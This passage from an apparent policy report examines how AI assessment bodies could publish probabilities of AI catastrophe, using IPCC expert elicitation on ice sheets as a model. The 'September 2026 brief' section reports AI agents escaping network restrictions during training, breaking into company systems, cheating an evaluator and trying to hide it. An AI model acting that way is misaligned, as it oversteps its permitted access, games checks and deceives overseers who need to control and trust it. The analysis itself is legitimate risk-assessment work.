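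However, the guidance is not entirely consistent. It also lets authors omit the confidence level beside a probability when that level is high or very high, which implies that they may publish a probability with lower confidence if they state the level. This reading would suit AI much better, because a government may prefer "between 0.1% and 10%, with low confidence" to no number at all.

The terms would be of little use for extinction. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% would both count as "very unlikely". The lowest category covers all probabilities from zero to 1%, so a one-in-a-million risk would get the same label as one 5,000 times as large. There is also evidence that people interpret such words differently when the consequences are severe. An AI assessment should give numbers, preferably on a logarithmic scale.

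Some of the note's advice resembles guidance on expert elicitation. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to earlier estimates. They suggest that each author write down a personal judgment before the discussion starts, and they encourage author teams to use formal elicitation where appropriate. They also require each chapter to include a "traceable account" that describes the evidence and reasoning behind each key finding.

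IPCC author teams have interpreted the relationship between confidence and likelihood in different ways and have not always explained how. An AI assessment body that copied the IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales would need somebody to check that its chapters used them consistently.

### The ice-sheet elicitation

The IPCC's treatment of melting ice is the closest precedent for how an assessment body could use an elicitation on AI. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the IPCC found too little published work to base an estimate on. The summary mentioned the omission, but an engineer who planned a sea wall from the range alone would have made no allowance for the least understood danger.

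Ice-sheet models improved over the following decade but still could not predict the worst cases well. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) therefore questioned 22 specialists at two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain, and weighted their answers using Cooke's classical model. Some of the team had already done a similar study, which de Vries and van de Wal criticised. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defended it in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* and examined the critics' own way of combining the answers.

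The specialists did not estimate the total rise directly. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces one of the questions. For a given amount of warming, each expert gave the usual three percentiles for the effect of new snow, of meltwater running off and of ice discharging into the sea. They did this separately for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, so each scenario had nine parts. These were the results for 2100, with the total including the expansion of warmer water and the melting of smaller glaciers:

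| Warming by 2100 | Ice sheets, median | Ice sheets, 95th percentile | Total rise, median | Total rise, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm | 69 cm | 36 to 126 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm | 111 cm | 62 to 238 cm |

With 5 °C of warming, the range for sea-level rise extends 127 cm above the median but only 49 cm below it. The upper end, which matters most to anyone building a flood barrier, is more than twice the highest value in the IPCC's previous report. By 2200, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets' contribution alone is 7.5 m. Bamber and colleagues concluded that planners should consider a rise of more than 2 m this century.

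The team also asked how the parts depend on each other. If Greenland and West Antarctica each had a 5% chance of adding a metre, the chance of both doing so would be 0.25% if they were independent, but could be as high as 5% if the same conditions destabilised both. Allowing for such dependence raised Bamber and colleagues' estimates by about 15%. That is much less than the factor of three in the three-link AI example, though the ice-sheet contributions are added together, while the probabilities of links in a chain are multiplied.

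Three percentiles still do not determine the shape of a distribution's tail. A separate study, *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses*, reports that when researchers fed expert judgments into a model of the ice sheet, the results depended considerably on which type of curve they fitted to the judgments, especially at the extremes. Extinction is at the extreme of almost any distribution, so an AI panel would have a worse version of this problem.

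The Sixth Assessment Report kept the elicitation apart from the ordinary model results. For very high emissions, it projected a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100, based on processes understood with at least medium confidence. A second projection, labelled "low confidence", drew on the judgments collected by Bamber's team and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* reports that the 83rd percentile of this second projection is 161 cm, 60 cm above the top of the ordinary range. Governments approved a summary stating that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 could not be ruled out.

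The IPCC took a published elicitation study, compared it with other evidence, and showed how much including it changed the worst case. It did not run the elicitation itself or adopt its median as a best estimate. An AI body could treat an elicitation the same way, giving a main range for the links that have good evidence and a separate, clearly labelled range for the rest.

Satellites have measured the ice sheets for decades, so the analysts could write calibration questions closely related to what the specialists were estimating. The specialists also agreed on what that was, a quantity expressed in millimetres. Of the steps that could lead to an AI catastrophe, only those in fields such as computer security and epidemiology offer anything comparable.

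Robert Kopp co-authored the ice-sheet elicitation and was also a lead author of the IPCC chapter that used it. Such conflicts of interest are common in a small field, and other authors and thousands of review comments limit the harm. But on a subject as disputed as human extinction from AI, the people who run an elicitation should not also judge how much weight it deserves.

### The International AI Safety Report

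Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the first large assessment of this kind for AI, the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, with contributions from 96 experts, appeared in January 2025, and the second, with contributions from more than 100, in February 2026. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel for the first edition. The panel commented on drafts but did not approve the text line by line, because the independent experts had the final say.

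The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and risks ranging from fraud to loss of control. In the 2025 edition's account of expert opinion on loss of control, some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it serious enough to deserve attention. The 2025 edition did not say how many experts held each view or what "modest" meant. Neither edition gives its own estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

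This is an honest description of a divided field, but a good survey would be more informative, because someone who gives 0.5% and someone who gives 15% could both be in the "modest" camp. The contributors could have been asked for their probabilities in private, before any discussion, and the spread printed.

The second edition had to account for a year of rapid change. In a discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio named the rise of AI agents as a key new risk. These systems can work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with each other with less human oversight. According to the second edition, current systems still lacked the abilities needed for a severe loss of control but were improving in relevant ways.

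### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a permanent body, by a resolution of 26 August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms by 117 votes to 2, and the United States cast one of the two votes against. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two.

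In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists its disciplines as core technical AI, applied AI, safety and infrastructure, and AI policy, ethics and impact. This range is wide for assessing AI in general, and the members include a philosopher and a specialist in children's use of the internet. But the list omits epidemiology and demography, which are needed to estimate the probability of the last steps in a causal chain leading to extinction.

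The panel wrote the report within three months of its first meeting, through a three-day gathering and more than 60 online meetings. It planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards. The members declare "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (presumably meaning "unanimous"), and no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which points members rejected, or how many members rejected each one.

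The findings also carry no ratings like the IPCC's. The panel writes, for instance, that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. An IPCC author would have had to rate the evidence and agreement behind that sentence. The panel also writes that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but does not estimate how likely this is. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which is true whether the probability of such harm is 50% or one in a million.

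The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more willing to use numbers in its economics chapter. Published forecasts of AI's effect on productivity range from less than 1% over ten years to scenarios in which output rises tenfold. As a reference point, the panel cites a large outside elicitation of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. The median economist expected US productivity to be growing by about 1.2% a year by 2030, or up to 2% if AI advances rapidly. The panel also reports that most of the disagreement was about how a given speed of AI progress would affect the economy.

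The UN panel has already used an outside expert elicitation on productivity, much as the IPCC did on ice. It did not use one on catastrophe, although similar forecasts of mass deaths from AI exist. The difference is partly justified, because statisticians will measure productivity in 2030. But the panel could still have included the published estimates of catastrophe, with their definitions and weaknesses, to show readers what probabilities have been given for a "contested" risk.

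### The September 2026 brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish short briefs between its annual reports. The first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September 2026 and concerns an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents that the company was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. According to the UN's page on the brief, the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

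*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer be sure of steering, limiting or shutting down an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio names three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it. He thinks all three were present in the incident the release discusses.

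An elicitation could reasonably start with these conditions. Security specialists could estimate how often agents will escape companies' test environments, and machine-learning researchers could estimate how often training will produce agents with goals that nobody intended. The incident also provides a few facts for calibration questions. But humans stopped the agents, so it provides little evidence about the later steps from a contained break-in to a disaster.

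The panel neither predicted severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This avoids the common mistake of assuming that the risk is small because there is no estimate of it, but it leaves governments with no sense of how large the risk is. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the brief's position that "no reliable estimate" of the likelihood of outcomes such as extinction is available. It objects that this supposedly neutral stance still serves to justify concern about AI models, when the law already gives grounds to act against careless companies.

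A court can hold OpenAI liable for a break-in without knowing the probability of extinction, but a government deciding whether to halt the training of more capable models needs some idea of it, because the costs of halting would be large and liability cannot compensate anybody for extinction.

### Speed and political approval

The IPCC worked on its sixth set of reports from 2015 to 2023. In AI, a chapter that spent two years in review would describe outdated systems. The UN panel, which the United Nations describes as "designed to move with the technology", is meant to avoid this problem by issuing an annual report and briefs. Its brief on OpenAI appeared within about two months of the incident.

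The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", however, and a report written in three months cannot go through anything like the IPCC's rounds of review. A sensible approach would be to publish news quickly and take longer over probabilities. An elicitation that took a few months could fit between two annual reports. According to the UN's page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next report will inform a meeting of governments in May 2027.

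Line-by-line approval by governments is harder to defend for AI. In 2014, government delegates had IPCC authors remove figures from a summary because the figures grouped countries' emissions by national income, which mattered in negotiations over who should pay. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Delegates from countries with large AI companies would have similar reasons to bargain over a probability of extinction.

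Supporters of government approval argue that governments cannot easily disown a text they have agreed to. The record is mixed. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5 °C of warming, and two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a UN climate conference from "welcoming" it. The UN's AI panel avoids negotiations over approval because its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, but this also makes the findings easier for governments to ignore.

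As a compromise, governments could approve the procedure for an elicitation but have no say over its result. They could agree on the questions, the rules for choosing experts and the method of pooling the experts' answers before anyone gave one. That would be rational consensus in Cooke's sense, with governments as the group that agrees.

### The pull towards caution

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues examined IPCC projections and other environmental assessments and argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They thought that norms such as restraint and scepticism, along with fear of being attacked for alarmism, push scientists towards underestimates, and they cited the IPCC's early treatment of ice loss as one example. In *Discerning Experts* (2019), Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues studied assessments of acid rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic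 ice sheet. They found that assessors often try hard to present a unanimous view and can leave out points on which they disagree.

These case studies may not be representative, since people who look for underestimates will find some. But the tendency towards caution has had practical effects. According to the website of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), a study for London took the IPCC's range for sea-level rise and added estimates of ice melt from other research, which gave an upper limit of 1.9 m by 2100. The consensus range was apparently insufficient for planning the city's protection against the worst case.

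Caution could have opposite effects in an AI assessment. Authors who fear ridicule may leave extinction out, while those who fear missing a disaster may hint at it without giving a number that critics could attack. People who put the risk at 0.01% and people who put it at 50% can all agree to an undramatic statement such as "No reliable estimate is available".

The usual remedy is to publish minority views. A report can print a signed dissent, as judges do, so that an unusual opinion is not lost in the average. This works best if the dissenters give numbers. If 36 members of a panel put a risk between 0.1% and 5% and four put it above 30%, readers should see both groups' estimates and reasons. Private estimates collected before the first discussion would show whether the minority was originally larger.

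### Thin literature and disputed members

The quality of an assessment is limited by the research it reviews. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes the deliberate creation of pandemics by private groups among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise this requires, but the size of the risk and the conditions under which it would lead to a pandemic are poorly understood. There is even less research on the whole route from AI to extinction.

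The panel's mandate is to analyse existing research, so it probably could not run an elicitation itself. It could publish a list of the links it most needs estimates for, and a research foundation or a national AI institute could pay an independent team to produce the estimates. The panel would then review the result like any other study. If experts have no evidence about a link, however, a careful elicitation will mostly reveal that, and the panel should be free to reject the number.

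The choice of members will stay controversial whatever the panel does. Tucker and colleagues criticise its "structural opacity". The United States has two of the 40 seats, although by the panel's figures American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. Allocating seats by the size of each country's AI industry would be worse, because the countries with the most to lose from regulation would dominate. The panel still needs people with inside knowledge of the latest systems, but it could invite them as non-voting witnesses.

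Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, whose preliminary report cites the Safety Report repeatedly, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. He is also well known for warning about the dangers of AI, which gives sceptics an easy reason to dismiss both. A separate steering group for any elicitation, with a convinced sceptic as co-chair, would help with both problems.

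The resolution that created the panel also restricts it to non-military matters, which excludes autonomous weapons and military chemical and biological risks. This is a serious gap for an estimate of extinction risk, because a nuclear war or a state's biological weapons could be among the main routes from AI to mass death. The panel could assess an elicitation only for the civilian routes, and another body would have to cover the military ones before anyone could give a total probability.
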